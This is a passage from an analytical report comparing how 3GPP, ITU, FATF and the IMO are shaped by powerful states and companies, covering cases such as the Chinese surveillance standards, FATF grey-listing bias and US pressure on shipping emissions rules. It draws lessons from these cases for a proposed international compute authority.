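Small companies can join, but they have to keep attending meetings to have influence. A member loses its vote after missing three face-to-face meetings of a group in a row. Qualcomm, a much larger company, was sending 60 people in 2018, according to CircleID. A smaller company that thinks a chair has treated it unfairly can complain within 3GPP or go to court, as TruePosition did in an antitrust case against Ericsson. In that case, 3GPP's governing bodies did not think the chair had broken 3GPP's procedures. The US patent office recently started a pilot program to encourage small companies, universities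 and non-profits to take part in standards work.

Phone users are almost absent from 3GPP. Nearly all participants come from companies, and the industry associations that advise 3GPP on what the market needs have no vote in its technical groups.

A similar body could write the specification for the security chip in Buterin's proposal. Rival chip makers would probably stop one another from getting their own patents into it. But they would all want a chip that was cheap to add and never shut down a paying customer by mistake, and no one might be responsible for checking how easily it could be broken.

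## The International Telecommunication Union: rival states and their companies

Only governments vote on treaties and elections at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, whereas companies vote at 3GPP. Governments founded ITU in 1865 to coordinate telegraph services, and it now has 194 member states. Companies, universities and other organizations can join too, and they do much of the technical drafting. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) gives their number as roughly 900, while ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* gives it as over 1,000.

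The member states meet every four years at a Plenipotentiary Conference. According to ITU, each has one vote unless it is behind on its payments. They elect five senior officials, led by the secretary-general, by secret ballot. They also choose the 48 states on the Council, which oversees ITU between conferences, and the 12 members of the Radio Regulations Board.

The ITU's power varies greatly between its three sectors. The radiocommunication sector manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits under a treaty that binds governments, and the Radio Regulations Board hears disputes about the treaty. The standardization sector publishes technical recommendations, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The development sector helps poorer countries build networks and train staff.

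Most technical recommendations pass without a vote. A study group of governments and companies agrees on a text, which becomes final after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a serious objection. When a recommendation affects policy or regulation, the ITU must consult governments first, and a single government at the meeting can block approval. It therefore matters a lot whether a draft counts as technical.

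### Facial recognition standards from Chinese companies

In December 2019, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported on leaked ITU documents. Companies including the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

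Campaigners objected that the drafts were closer to policy recommendations than to technical standards, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). LiCAS News reported that one draft required systems to store data about the faces they detected. A technical standard might specify an image format, so that one company's cameras work with another's software. Whether to keep a record of everyone who walks past a camera is a privacy question that a legislature would normally decide.

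The companies also had an interest in the answer, because a company that wrote an ITU standard around its own products has an advantage when a city's tender asks for cameras that meet that standard. Two months before the leak, the United States had put eight Chinese firms, including Dahua, on its Entity List for their alleged role in abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

Press reports say that developing countries often turn ITU standards into policy. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* quotes a claim that African states "tend to go along" with China and ITU because they lack resources. This is plausible, since a ministry with few telecom engineers saves a lot of work by copying an international text. But the claim is about ITU standards in general, and there seems to be no published count of the countries that adopted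 the surveillance standards.

A September 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. The Chinese figure is usually cited in this context, but the standards in the leaked documents were still drafts at the time, so they can't have caused those sales. It is at least as likely that the Chinese companies wanted standards to match equipment they were already selling.

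Western companies do much of their standards work outside the ITU. Biometric Update notes that European and North American businesses participate heavily in 3GPP, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). China came late to those bodies, after others had written many of the basic standards and filled many of the posts. From China's point of view, ZTE was doing at the ITU what Ericsson and Qualcomm had done for decades at 3GPP.

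This is a good answer to the charge that Chinese companies were cheating, but it doesn't address what the drafts required. It also suggests a reason for concern, because if rival companies send their best engineers to other bodies, a Chinese draft at the ITU will probably face less expert opposition than a Huawei proposal does at 3GPP.

The evidence shows that Chinese companies tried to shape the standards for their own benefit. This would count as capture only if the final standards also harmed privacy and governments or buyers followed them, and there is little public evidence of either.

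### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules that computers use to send data across the internet. It splits the data into packets, each labeled with the addresses of the sender and the recipient. Networks pass the packets on as best they can, with no guarantee of when or whether each one will arrive.

In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the ITU to start work on a replacement for the Internet Protocol, called New IP. They argued that the existing protocol would not be good enough for uses such as remote surgery and holograms. In New IP, packets could carry instructions, such as a delivery deadline, and addresses could vary in length, so that a tiny sensor could have a short one. The new protocol would also connect very different kinds of network, such as satellites and factory systems, and build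 security into the network, partly by checking who was sending the data.

Critics worried most about this last feature, because a network that checks every sender can also track people and could cut off anyone its operator wanted to silence. Huawei replied that it was solving technical problems and had not built any control into the design. Both could be right, since a tool that blocks the source of a cyberattack would block a dissident just as well.

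The IETF, which maintains the existing protocol, answered in March 2020 that it saw no need for a replacement. It warned that designing one from the top down would split the internet into islands that could not communicate reliably. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, and the organization that hands out internet addresses in Europe also objected. The United States, Britain and other Western governments opposed the plan, while Russia reportedly backed it.

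The opponents had interests of their own, since the IETF was defending its role in setting internet standards and American companies had profited greatly from the existing internet. But the IETF's technical argument was strong. Its engineers had already extended the protocol many times, and the proposers had not shown why further extensions would fail.

New IP never became an ITU work program. The standardization sector did not adopt it at its next assembly, in 2022, though related ideas have come back under other names, such as "IPv6+".

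The groups that considered New IP worked by consensus, so determined opposition from a few governments was enough to stop it, and ITU's rule of one vote per state had little to do with the result. A few governments could have stopped a good proposal in the same way. Even if ITU had approved New IP, the standard would have been voluntary, and network operators around the world would have had to buy new equipment to adopt a protocol that hardly anybody else was using yet.

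The wider argument about ITU's role in the internet continued. At the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, some governments wanted bigger changes to ITU's resolution on IP networks, but American negotiators managed to "hold the line", according to USCIB, an American business association. Alexander, who used to manage internet policy for the US government, thinks these battles are now fading. That may be too optimistic. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that before the 2026 conference in Doha, governments again submitted proposals on internet addresses and on reopening ITU's telecommunications treaty, and the Internet Society again opposed them.

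### What the elections show about blocs

In 2022, ITU's members elected a successor to Houlin Zhao, the Chinese secretary-general, who had served the maximum two terms. The American Doreen Bogdan-Martin beat the Russian Rashid Ismailov by 139 votes to 25, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU*. Many people saw the contest as a choice between an internet in which companies and civil society have a large role and one that governments control.

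The United States has far fewer than 139 allies, so many countries that often disagree with it must have voted for its candidate, and the election was not simply a contest between blocs. Bogdan-Martin may have been helped by her experience, since she had worked at ITU since the 1990s and already ran its development sector, and by Russia's invasion of Ukraine seven months earlier. The ballot was secret, so nobody can say how much each factor mattered. In the race for deputy secretary-general, two countries friendly to Washington competed, and Lithuania's candidate beat South Korea's by 105 votes to 59.

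Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed in Doha in November 2026 and won 164 of the 173 votes. The race for deputy was much closer. According to ComNews' *Одна голова хорошо, а двух нет* (2026), three candidates were still in it after two rounds, before Adel Darwish of Bahrain won. Candidates from Estonia, France and Japan took the other three senior posts. Alexander writes that this leaves democratic nations in control of the leadership. They hold four of the five posts, and the exception is Bahrain, a monarchy whose king holds most of the power.

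Antipov's *Впервые за 75 лет остались за бортом* (2026) reports that Russia tried to regain the Council seat it had lost in 2022 after 75 years. It won 72 votes, which was not enough. The five seats for Eastern Europe and Northern Asia went to Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). Four of these countries belong to the European Union, and none is in Central Asia. States from every region vote on every seat, so a region can get representatives that most of its own members did not choose.

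Russia also ran for the Radio Regulations Board. Its candidate received 58 votes and lost to those from Azerbaijan (111) and Kazakhstan (70), who took the two seats, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). The board seat was the more sensitive post because the board hears complaints about interference with satellite signals. ITU had already upheld complaints against Russia, according to h.ua's *Росія змагається за дві керівні посади в Міжнародному союзі електрозв'язку* (2026). Under ITU's constitution, a Russian member would have had to stay out of cases directly concerning Russia, but could still have helped write the procedures for all cases.

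Some UN diplomats told Reuters that countries were becoming less willing to oppose Russia openly. The election results don't show whether this is true. Russia won 72 votes for the Council, while its candidate for secretary-general won 25 in 2022, but the totals aren't directly comparable because members could vote for several candidates at once in the Council election.

China and the United States both won seats on the Council and the board. Neither country controls either body, but both will be present when the Council discusses the budget and when the board interprets the treaty.

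### The argument over AI in Doha

ITU adopted its first resolution on AI at the 2022 conference, after proposals from the United States, Canada and European governments. *Resolution 214* (2022) is a modest text that tells ITU to keep working on AI "related to telecommunications" within its existing mandate, and notes that several other organizations are already writing AI standards and principles.

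ITU's staff have since developed a broader program. ITU's March 2026 *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* divided the agency's AI activities into three areas, including "Standards and Policy", and mentioned a request for more money.

The United States proposed that the resolution forbid ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and drop its references to shared concerns. It also wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a critical opinion piece by the former ITU official Anthony Rutkowski. The new name came from President Trump. ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported that in September the State Department had ordered diplomats in its international organizations bureau to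 use the term in all their communications.

A limit on ITU's AI work is defensible, because a telecom agency has no special expertise in ethics and other bodies are working on it. The name change is harder to defend, since it would have put one government's slogan into a text for 194 countries. Rutkowski calls the five other proposals modest. They came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam jointly.

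The conference ended on November 27 with an agreement to advance AI standards for security and interoperability between systems. Governments also promised to build technical expertise in developing countries. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the final texts. But ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what had happened to the American proposal, and only authorized users could read the provisional texts, so outsiders could not tell whether ITU was still allowed to work on AI governance.

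### What one vote per state prevents

A country doesn't get extra votes at the ITU for paying more into the budget or having a larger telecom industry. The United States and China together have two of the 194 votes, and no country can veto an election. Russia, which has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, lost an ITU election to Azerbaijan.

Countries with equal votes can still vote together. The three regional proposals on AI are better evidence of blocs than the secret ballots, because the proposals name the governments that backed them. Blocs help small countries, which can share the work of a few experts, but they also give a lot of influence to whoever drafts the common position. Africa has more Council seats than Europe or the Americas, but no African holds any of the five senior posts now that Estonia's Nele Leosk has unseated Zimbabwe's Cosmas Zavazava as head of the development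 sector.

Much of ITU's work also happens long before a vote. Member states sent 287 documents to the Doha conference, which lasted three weeks. A large delegation can assign somebody to each topic, while a delegation of two has to ignore most of them or trust a neighbor's advice. The people who chair study groups influence what gets discussed, so states compete for these posts too. In 2024 Ukraine blocked Russian candidates for study group leadership positions, according to h.ua. Countries that aren't great powers can use these methods too. Egypt proposed an AI resolution in the development sector, negotiated changes with countries that had concerns, and got it adopted by consensus, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Egypt will also chair one of the sector's study groups until 2029.

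Winning a vote may achieve little if the states that lose can refuse to sign the resulting treaty. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 of the 144 eligible states signed a revised telecommunications treaty. The United States and many European countries refused because they thought it could lead to government control of the internet, and they continued under the 1988 version.

A compute authority with one vote per state would also be vulnerable to vote-buying. Most countries have few or no large AI data centers, so a decision to stop the chips, or to keep them running, would do little harm to their own industries. A powerful state could offer such a country a loan or a new submarine cable in return for its vote, and the government might reasonably decide that the cable was worth more than the vote.

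## The Financial Action Task Force: how powerful and weak states are listed

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from) and against the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Unlike at the ITU, where weak states have the same vote as powerful ones, most weak states have no vote at FATF, although it grades them and can put them on a public list.

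The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, created FATF in 1989 together with the European Commission and eight smaller countries. FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. Nearly every other country belongs to one of nine regional bodies and has promised to follow FATF's standards.

These standards are not legally binding, and FATF enforces them mainly through two lists. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to fix them. The black list names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings, and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

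In June 2026 the grey list had 22 jurisdictions (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). None was a FATF member. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from the list and put Vietnam on notice for reforming too slowly (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

### From evaluation to listing

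Each country gets a full evaluation about once every ten years. FATF calls this a mutual evaluation because the assessors are mostly officials from other countries. They use a four-level scale to give 40 ratings for technical compliance (having the laws and agencies that FATF recommends) and 11 for effectiveness (getting results).

| Step | What happens | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical review | Assessors compare the country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations | Some |
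| 2. Effectiveness review | Assessors visit the country and rate 11 outcomes, such as whether it convicts money launderers | A lot |
| 3. Adoption | Member governments discuss the report, sometimes change ratings, and approve it | A lot |
| 4. Referral | A country with too many poor ratings goes to a review group | Very little, except that members can also nominate a country |
| 5. Observation | The country normally gets a year to fix the problems, and members decide whether it has done enough | A lot |
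| 6. Listing | The country agrees to an action plan and goes on the grey list, or risks the black list if it won't cooperate | Some |
| 7. Removal | Inspectors check that the country has carried out the plan, and members decide whether to remove it | A lot |

Step 4 uses precise thresholds. In the evaluation round that began in 2014, for example, a country went to the review group if at least 20 of its 40 technical ratings were in the bottom two levels, or if at least nine of its 11 effectiveness ratings were in the bottom two levels, including at least two in the lowest.

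But these counts are only as objective as the ratings that go into them. Assessors can read a law to find out whether it makes banks identify their customers. They have a much harder time judging whether a country convicts enough money launderers, because nobody knows how many there are.

Non-members are also at a disadvantage at step 3. According to *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (Littrell, 2021), FATF's staff and members can adjust the assessors' ratings, and a non-member typically doesn't hear about the adjustments until after the decision.

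### A ranking of 106 jurisdictions

Littrell turned the ratings into scores and ranked the 106 jurisdictions that had received an evaluation in this round by April 2021. The United States ranked 77th on technical compliance and 4th on effectiveness. Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state, ranked 9th on technical compliance and 102nd on effectiveness. Australia, Canada and New Zealand each ranked about 60 to 70 places higher on effectiveness than on technical compliance. None of the 19 jurisdictions on the grey list in early 2021 was a FATF member.

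Littrell then used a regression to separate the possible causes, covering the 61 jurisdictions with white or black majorities. With GDP in billions of dollars and GDP per person in thousands, the fullest version is roughly

effectiveness rank = 49 − 1.6 × ln(GDP) − 7.2 × ln(GDP per person) + 0.27 × technical rank + 20 if a small island + 22 if majority black − 18 if one of the four English-speaking countries above

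A higher number means a worse rank. A small island with a black majority therefore ranks 42 places worse than a mainland country with a white majority, even if the two are equally rich and have equally large economies and equally good laws. But a black majority made no significant difference to technical compliance. We would expect this pattern if bias entered where assessors had the most discretion.

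Littrell worked for the central bank of The Bahamas, a small island state that FATF had taken off the grey list only in December 2020. The paper gives a personal view, and Littrell had more reason than most to look for unfairness, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. Littrell also concedes that running so many variables on 61 cases invites the charge of "data torture". The regression excludes Vanuatu, the most extreme example, because Littrell classed it with Asia and the Pacific.

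The equation also makes the American result less surprising. It predicts an effectiveness rank of about 23rd for a country with the wealth, economic size and technical rank of the United States, before any bonus for being one of the four. So wealth and size account for most of the gap between 77th and 4th. The 18-place bonus is not statistically significant.

Timing may explain part of the small islands' result. Between full evaluations, FATF and the regional bodies raise a country's technical ratings when it improves its laws, but they normally don't change its effectiveness ratings. The five jurisdictions that ranked much better on laws than on effectiveness were Vanuatu, Mauritius, the Cayman Islands, Iceland, and Trinidad and Tobago. All five spent time on the grey list, which gave them a strong reason to rewrite their laws quickly. If Littrell used the updated ratings, as seems likely,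 the ranking compares their revised laws with effectiveness ratings from before the revisions.

### Whether real differences explain the pattern

FATF sometimes puts its own members on the grey list. Iceland was listed from October 2019 to October 2020, a few months outside Littrell's snapshot. Turkey was listed from October 2021 to June 2024. South Africa was listed in February 2023 and removed in October 2025. It was still under review earlier that year, according to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2025). Turkey and South Africa both belong to the G20, so FATF membership and a fairly large economy do not guarantee protection, although no G7 country has ever been listed.

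Rich countries may simply be better at this work. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used ratings from two rounds that covered nearly every country in the world. They found that countries with twice the GDP per person scored 0.16 to 0.27 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, about half a standard deviation. More populous countries also scored higher. Fracassi and colleagues think fixed costs are the likely reason, because a country needs trained investigators, a financial intelligence unit and bank inspectors whether it has 300,000 people or 300 million.

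This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't rule out bias. FATF's own assessors assign the scores, so the same correlation would appear if they were too generous to rich countries. Fracassi and colleagues also stress that the correlation does not show cause and effect.

There is a little independent evidence. Three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, posed as customers, sometimes making suspicious requests, to see which banks around the world would open an account without proper documents. Littrell obtained their results for 87 countries. Of the 15 countries that Littrell counts as FATF's original members, five were in the best quarter, three in the second, five in the third and two in the worst, which is only slightly better than chance. By contrast, nine of the ten original members with a full evaluation were in the top quarter of Littrell's effectiveness ranking.

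These results count against the view that FATF's founders are uniquely good at keeping dirty money out. But they test only one kind of bank behavior, while FATF's effectiveness ratings also cover prosecutions, confiscated assets and cooperation with foreign police. Littrell points out that large money-laundering fines fall mostly on banks in rich countries, and takes this as a sign that those countries have a lot of dirty money. FATF could instead take it as a sign of strict enforcement, and both interpretations are probably right to some extent.

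Wealth and administrative capacity probably explain a large part of the pattern, and assessors' judgment probably adds to it. Nobody has shown that powerful countries deliberately arranged the higher ratings, so this does not prove great-power capture. These countries may not have needed to, because FATF's founders wrote standards that suited large financial centers with well-funded police forces, and officials with the same background now decide what an effective system looks like.

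In 2024 FATF tried to fix part of the problem by changing its rules so that the review group would concentrate on FATF members, other high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. The group now normally reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk. The new evaluation round is still at an early stage, so the grey list mostly reflects the old rules.

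### The 2026 evaluation of the United States

FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on December 1, 2026, after assessors visited in March. Nine of the 11 effectiveness ratings and 30 of the 40 technical ratings were in the top two levels, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a critical blog post that quotes the report at length.

The other two effectiveness ratings were "low", the bottom level. One was for supervising professions outside finance, such as lawyers and real estate agents, who can help criminals hide money. The other was for transparency about who really owns companies, which the United States was also rated "low" on in 2016.

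In 2024 the United States began requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, a rule that would have covered about 32 million companies. The Treasury exempted American companies and American owners in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. The assessors estimated that the rule now covers fewer than 12,000 foreign companies a year. They found no "clear-risk based justification" for leaving out American owners and told the United States to end that exemption.

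FATF's assessors were therefore willing to criticize its most powerful member plainly. But the consequences are mild, because the United States must only report on its progress and complete a list of reforms within three years. Anadolu Ajansı's *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026) called this "increased monitoring", which is the official name for the grey list, but the US process is separate and much less serious.

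The United States' ten weak technical ratings and two weak effectiveness ratings are far below the thresholds of 20 and nine. A small country with the same ratings would also have avoided review, so this mild treatment isn't by itself evidence of favoritism. But the thresholds depend on the number of weak ratings, not on how much dirty money could pass through each weakness. Anonymous companies in the world's largest economy can probably hide more dirty money than Vanuatu's banks hold in total deposits, but FATF counts them as one poor outcome out of 11.

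### The United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and Russia

FATF put the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on the grey list in March 2022 and took it off in February 2024. Press reports said that European governments had lobbied for the removal. Campaigners thought it came too early, because Dubai was still attracting gold and property buyers with money of doubtful origin. The European Parliament seems to have had similar doubts, and in April 2024 it blocked a plan to take the UAE off the European Union's list of high-risk countries. The EU removed the UAE from that list in 2025.

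The UAE had also done a lot to earn its removal. It had increased fines and prosecutions, and FATF had sent inspectors to check. Its two years on the list were not unusually short. Mauritius left after 20 months and Iceland after 12. Lobbying may have helped, but FATF's members deliberate in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the decision.

Pakistan had a harder time. The United States and three European countries nominated it in early 2018, so its listing began with a political decision rather than a count of ratings. China, Turkey and the Gulf states reportedly objected at first, but only Turkey continued to object, and it couldn't block the listing alone. Pakistan joined the list that June. By June 2021 it had completed 26 of the 27 items in its action plan, but FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan based on a newer evaluation. FATF removed Pakistan from the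 list in October 2022.

In 2021 the foreign minister of India, a FATF member and Pakistan's main rival, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list "due to us". Like Olney's letter about the American railroad commission, this is a claim by an interested party, and politicians have good reason to exaggerate their influence to their supporters. Pakistan also had real weaknesses. It jailed leaders of banned militant groups only after the listing, which suggests that the pressure served FATF's mandate as well as India's interests. Indian officials said in 2025 that they would press for Pakistan to go back on the list, but it was not among the 22 countries there in June 2026. India can evidently add to the pressure on Pakistan, but it can't get a listing whenever it wants.

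FATF punished Russia, a powerful country, without listing it. It suspended Russia's membership on February 24, 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, because it considered the war contrary to its core principles. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, citing Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea. FATF has not done so, and Russia reportedly warned friendly governments of consequences if they allowed a listing.

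FATF's refusal to list Russia is easy to defend on technical grounds, because Russia did fairly well in its last evaluation, in 2019. The suspension of Russia's membership is harder to reconcile with FATF's role as a technical body, because the invasion of Ukraine was not a failure of bank supervision. A small country doing the same business with North Korea would probably have been put on one of the two lists sooner, but no comparable case exists to test this.

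The European Union's separate list of tax havens treats countries much less equally than FATF does. The EU started it in 2017 and screens only countries outside the EU. The charity Oxfam has argued that Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands would be on the list if the EU applied its own criteria to its members. FATF evaluates its members by the same written standards as other countries, so critics like Littrell can compare how it treats them.

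### What listing costs

The grey list puts pressure on countries through banks, which may close accounts or delay payments to avoid trouble with their own regulators. The list itself doesn't oblige anyone to stop doing business with a country.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated the effect of listing in two ways. They compared money flows before and after listing, accounting for many other economic factors, and they looked for a jump when FATF published its decision. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that is $130 million to $260 million. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

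Other research, using a more complete record of listings and newer statistical methods, has found no significant link between grey- or blacklisting and cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Interviews and other evidence about how banks make decisions suggest this may be because a label on a whole country adds little to what they know. Banks already have to check customers against dozens of conflicting lists, and they buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients. Many governments still believe a listing will hurt them, and they change their laws to avoid one.

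The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Much of the earlier work relied on annual figures, which can hide a drop that lasts a few months. Banks may also pull back during the evaluation, before the listing that researchers treat as the starting point. Research on payment messages between banks found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Lagarda and Verastegui also found a clearer effect on inflows than on outflows. Listing probably does some harm in the short term, but the evidence for lasting damage is weak.

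Lagarda and Verastegui also found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, so a listing would hurt weak countries more even if FATF treated every country the same. The United States has less to fear because banks everywhere need access to dollars. That may be one reason it could drop its ownership rule for American companies while an evaluation was under way.

Evaluations have effects whether or not a listing follows. Fracassi and colleagues compared countries under evaluation with similar countries that had not yet been evaluated. Over four years, trade fell by 3.7 percent, foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent, and detected cases of money laundering rose by 31 percent. They found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud, though crime data are poor and four years may be too short for a change to appear.

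A compute authority built on Buterin's design could not penalize a single country by withholding permission, because the same signatures keep every covered machine running. Uneven treatment would be more likely in verification. Inspectors would have to judge whether a government could actually find hidden data centers, and they would probably give a large country with an impressive technical agency the benefit of the doubt, even though it had the most places to hide them. Outsiders could check those judgments as Findley, Nielson and Sharman checked banks, for example by trying in many countries to buy large AI chips that lack the required security hardware, and publishing how often they succeeded.

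## Shipping and chemical weapons: pressure from great powers

Powerful states seem to do well at FATF without threatening anyone. The United States and Russia have applied pressure much more directly at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

### A price on ship emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is a United Nations agency in London that writes the rules for international shipping, and each of its 176 members has one vote. Ships produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 IMO's members unanimously agreed to bring these emissions to net zero by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was their plan to do it.

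The framework combines a fuel standard with a price on emissions. It would apply to large ships, which produce 85 percent of the industry's emissions (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). These ships would have to cut the greenhouse gases they emit per unit of energy, counting emissions from both making and burning the fuel. The easier of the two targets is a cut of 4 percent in 2028, rising to 30 percent in 2035, and the harder is a cut of 17 percent, rising to 43 percent (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*). A ship that misses only the harder target would pay $100 for each tonne of the shortfall. Any part of the shortfall below the easier target would cost $380 a tonne.

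Suppose a ship emits 10,000 tonnes in 2028 and has made no cuts. The 400 tonnes by which it misses the easier target would cost $152,000, and the next 1,300 tonnes, up to the harder target, would cost $130,000. The total is $282,000, or about $28 for every tonne the ship emits. The money would go into an IMO fund that rewards the cleanest ships and helps poorer countries with the transition. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the fund to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first.

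### From approval to delay

Pacific island states wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions. According to Gabbatiss, more than 60 countries supported a levy, and one analysis found they could probably have won a vote. They gave it up hoping for a broader agreement, but didn't get one. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia called a vote on the compromise, and members approved it 63 to 16, with about two dozen abstentions. The United States had walked out during the week. It had also sent the other countries a letter threatening "reciprocal measures" to offset any fees on American ships, as E&E News' *Trump tries to sink shipping talks with new climate attack* reported.

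Members still had to adopt the framework formally in October, which required two-thirds of the votes. In August, four American cabinet secretaries warned in the US Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025) that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if other members didn't help it stop the measure. On October 10, the administration said it was considering port fees, sanctions, and a ban on ships entering American ports, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025).

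On October 17, before members could vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. If four countries had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied and the motion would have failed.

S&P Global and *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), from the engine makers' association CIMAC, identify most of the countries that changed position. AFP's *US sinks international deal on decarbonising ships* (2025) adds Argentina.

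| Country | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China, India, Panama | Voted for the framework | Voted for delay |
| Cyprus, Greece, Japan, South Korea | Voted for the framework | Abstained on delay |
| Argentina | Abstained | Opposed the framework |
| Some Pacific island states | Abstained | Supported the framework |

Delegations that changed position account for only part of the result. The side opposing or delaying the framework gained 41 votes between April and October. In net terms, 14 of these came from the framework's supporters, 3 from abstainers, and 24 from a rise in turnout from 103 delegations to 127, according to CIMAC. More than half of the increase therefore corresponds to delegations that hadn't voted in April, including the United States.

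### How much the threats mattered

*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek) cites nine diplomats involved in the talks who described American threats. An Asian ambassador heard that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore at American ports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly called several small Caribbean and Latin American countries to threaten retaliation. American officials threatened to bar a Jamaican negotiator from the United States for life, according to two people other than the negotiator.

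European negotiators reported similar treatment. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a European official who had heard of people being called to the American embassy in London and told that family members could lose their visas.

The White House and the State Department denied that American officials had intimidated anyone, and a White House spokesperson accused IMO of bullying countries. But they had themselves published the threats against countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at a public event that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries and had recruited Rubio and the commerce secretary to make more calls. Wright may have exaggerated his part in the result, as the Indian foreign minister may have when he boasted about Pakistan, but in this case people who received the threats have also described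 them.

Visa threats are a plausible reason for small countries to change their votes. AFP notes that the Philippines supplies more seafarers than any other country and that some Caribbean islands depend on cruise ships. The threats are a much weaker explanation for China, which had reaffirmed its support for the framework just before the vote. Greece, Cyprus and Japan have large shipping industries to protect. Seas At Risk, an environmental group that wanted the framework, says in *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* that some countries were unsure what each procedural vote would lead to.

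The UCL researchers considered American and Saudi pressure central but found the full explanation hard to untangle, according to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*. They also noticed that many of the countries that had been negative about adopting the framework went back to negotiating its details the following week. Governments that feared punishment more than they disliked the framework would behave this way, but so would governments that wanted more time. The margin was so narrow that the threats needed to change only a handful of votes to decide the outcome, and they probably did, although nobody can prove it.

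### What happened a year later

The United States kept up the pressure in February 2026, when the State Department was drafting a cable to warn dozens of countries against a climate fee on shipping (Schonhardt, *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*, 2026). Laura DiBella, the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission, told the Financial Times that she had warned countries with large ship registers of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan (MarineLink, *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2026).

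IMO's environment committee did not adopt the framework when it met again from November 30 to December 4, 2026. IMO had reserved the last day for the adoption vote, but on the opening morning it gave that day to the committee's ordinary business, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reported that the decision moved to 2027.

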